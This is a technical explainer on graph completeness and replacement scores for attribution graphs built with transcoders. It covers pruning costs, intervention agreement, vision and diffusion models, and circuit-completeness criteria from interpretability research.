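The graph completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the strength of all paths to the output that comes from paths starting at tokens rather than error nodes. It is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at a token rather than an error node, if each step picks a source with probability equal to its share of the current node's input.

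For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature A, A gets 80% from feature B, and B gets 80% from a token, with error nodes supplying the rest each time. Every node is 80% explained, so the completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. The completeness score counts the explained share of each node's input separately, while the replacement score multiplies these shares along the path.

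This explains how two graphs can have nearly equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores. On a prompt about contacting a patent examiner, Ameisen and colleagues compared 10 million cross-layer transcoder features with 10 million per-layer ones, which write only to their own layer. Completeness was 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer ones, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Per-layer transcoders produce longer paths because similar features activate one another layer after layer. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores. The match is partly luck, since the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

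### Published values

Across 260 test prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching to cross-layer transcoders improved both scores the most. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns. Their largest transcoder for the research model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features.

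Other groups have since built open versions of the method. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that computes graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore features without writing code. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) added *CLT-Forge*, software for training cross-layer transcoders. They report a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

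These scores are higher than those for the research model's patent prompt, although the transcoders in *CLT-Forge* leave 20–30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with a reconstruction error of 11.5% for the research model, if the two papers normalise in similar ways. The scores therefore depend on the model and the prompts as well as on the transcoder, so comparing them between papers is of little use for judging which transcoder is better. Draye and colleagues also tried to train directly for a high replacement score, but found the results unstable and noisy.

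### What pruning costs

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so analysts prune it. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. When Ameisen and colleagues recompute the scores, they count pruned nodes as errors. For one prompt, which the model completes with an acronym, the trade-off was as follows.

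| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A score for the full graph therefore doesn't describe the pruned graph that a reader sees. The simplified diagrams in the paper leave out even more, including nodes that are necessary but uninteresting, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams.

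Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, scored diagrams that group the features of an attribution graph. They used Gemma-2-2B's graph for a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their program sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight labelled groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". The resulting diagram had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A handmade diagram, with 21 features in five groups, scored 0.70 and 0.30.

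They then tested both diagrams on prompts about the 49 other states. They suppressed the original state's features, amplified the Dallas diagram's features, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". It did so for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the handmade ones, so much higher scores came with almost no extra control over the answer. Amplifying the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels, worked for at most 6 states, and random features never worked. Choosing features by influence, which weights the completeness score, did not find the ones that determine which city the model names.

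### How far interventions agree

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs against the real model in several ways. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in turn and recorded how much later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Influence was also a better predictor of a feature's effect on the model's output than direct edges or activation size.

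Some of this agreement is automatic. If attention stays frozen, changing a feature must change each feature it feeds directly by nearly the amount on the edge between them, because the graph and the intervention use the same linear weights. Only the indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second that changes a third, test the graph.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested an effect of this kind in the Qwen-3 models. When the 14-billion-parameter model is asked to continue a sentence about someone who handles financial records, it writes "an", as "accountant" requires. The graph contains an "accountant" feature that feeds features for saying "a" or "an". Switching off such planning features made the correct article less likely when it was "an", and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze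 the other features, so the planning features work partly through intermediate steps, as they do in the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues got a less favourable result from a broader test, in which they made the same change in the real model and in the version built from features and error nodes, then compared the effects. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences compounded over further layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, although they had better graph scores. A higher completeness score therefore does not guarantee that a graph predicts the effects of interventions better.

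### Images and truncated graphs

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, 2026) built attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4B, which takes both images and text. The sum of a node's incoming edges, which they describe as a complete additive explanation, is complete only because it includes error nodes, and their formula leaves out the constant bias terms in their transcoders. They ran their interventions, such as replacing features for Mars with features for Earth, on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. These experiments therefore show that the graph describes the replacement model, and they are weaker evidence about Gemma itself.

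*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies attribution graphs to diffusion transformers, which generate a picture by removing noise in several steps. It explains the input to one feature at one step, rather than the whole picture. It first adds up the constant contributions, such as biases, and subtracts them from the feature's input. Before any pruning, the edges sum exactly to the remainder.

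Mazur and colleagues limit each graph to 1,000 backward passes, about 40 minutes on one processor, because the graphs are so large. Many features therefore appear in the graph without incoming edges. The researchers move the contributions of these unexpanded features into truncation-error nodes, separate from the nodes for reconstruction error. This distinction is useful because more computing time reduces truncation error, while reducing reconstruction error requires a better transcoder.

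For features of the image, the features in a pruned graph carried 46% of the total being explained, error nodes of both kinds carried 30%, inputs carried 12%, and thresholds and pruning accounted for the remaining 12%. For features of the text prompt, the features in the graph carried 84%. These are shares of the quantity being explained, so they aren't comparable with the graph completeness score, which uses influence-weighted shares of absolute inputs. To shrink the graphs, Mazur and colleagues also sum each feature's contributions over all image positions, which preserves the total but can hide contributions of opposite sign because they cancel.

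### What the scores omit

Frozen attention creates no error nodes, so neither score falls when the important computation happens in attention. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but did not show how the model determined that the option was correct.

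A transcoder can also produce the right outputs through a different computation from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute a different function on other data. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed this chain into first-layer features. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the model actually uses the chain. Shorter paths also tend to raise the replacement score.

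The graphs show only active features, but inactive features can matter too. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. An explanation of why the model answered a question therefore has to include inactive features, which an analyst has to add by hand.

Finally, the scores don't depend on whether anyone can interpret the features. An analyst who used every neuron of every MLP layer as a feature would have no reconstruction error, so both scores would be 1. Concept-based completeness scores have the same flaw, since random concept vectors that span a layer also get a perfect score.

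As with concepts, a low completeness score is more informative than a high one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, but they could not find where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

### Circuit completeness

Researchers who look for circuits use "completeness" in a third sense. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, such as attention heads, that carries out a particular task. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small works out who receives something in a sentence. According to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, they introduced three criteria for judging a circuit. A faithful circuit performs the task as well as the whole model, a minimal one contains nothing unnecessary, and a complete one contains every component that matters.

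To test completeness, they knock out the same components in the circuit and in the whole model. If F measures performance on the task, M is the model and C the circuit, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every subset K of the circuit. Suppose a model succeeds whenever component a or component b is working. The circuit containing only a is faithful, because it succeeds whenever the model does. But if K is a, the circuit fails while the model still succeeds through b. The difference is 1, so the circuit is incomplete.

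*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts combinations of components into AND, OR and ADDER gates and presents a framework for identifying each kind. Common search methods can miss some of these gates. Removing one component at a time from an intact model reveals both parts of an AND gate, since the output needs both, but neither part of an OR gate. Restoring one component at a time to a disabled model does the reverse. Each part of an ADDER gate contributes separately, so both methods can find it.

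A full test of completeness would cover every subset of a circuit's components, and a circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets. Researchers therefore search for subsets that give large differences between the circuit and the model. The open-source library auto_circuit has a function, *Same under knockouts*, that plots this difference with and without knockouts.

The criterion also overlaps with faithfulness, because when K is empty the formula compares the circuit with the model. An unfaithful circuit therefore can't pass, and *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that removing components from one can make it complete. In its example, a circuit made of A and "+1" is incomplete, while A alone is complete. This can happen if a third component subtracts the 1, so that including the addition without the subtraction gives the wrong answer. A poor score thus doesn't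 show whether the circuit lacks a component or contains a harmful one.

Marks and colleagues use a simpler test for sparse feature circuits, whose components are sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads. They remove the circuit and measure how well the rest of the model does the task. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the remainder should do no better than a model with all its features removed. In the OR example, removing a leaves b, which still solves the task, so the test correctly shows that the circuit is incomplete. With an AND gate, a circuit containing only one half would pass, because the other half can't do the task alone. That circuit would fail the faithfulness test, so an analyst needs both tests.

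An attribution graph can have a completeness score of 1 and still fail Wang and colleagues' test. If a and b are both active on a prompt, the graph includes both. But some components become active only after an intervention disables others, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that these components can dampen the effects of interventions in the team's experiments. Such a component contributes nothing on the original prompt, so it has no node in the graph and adds no error.
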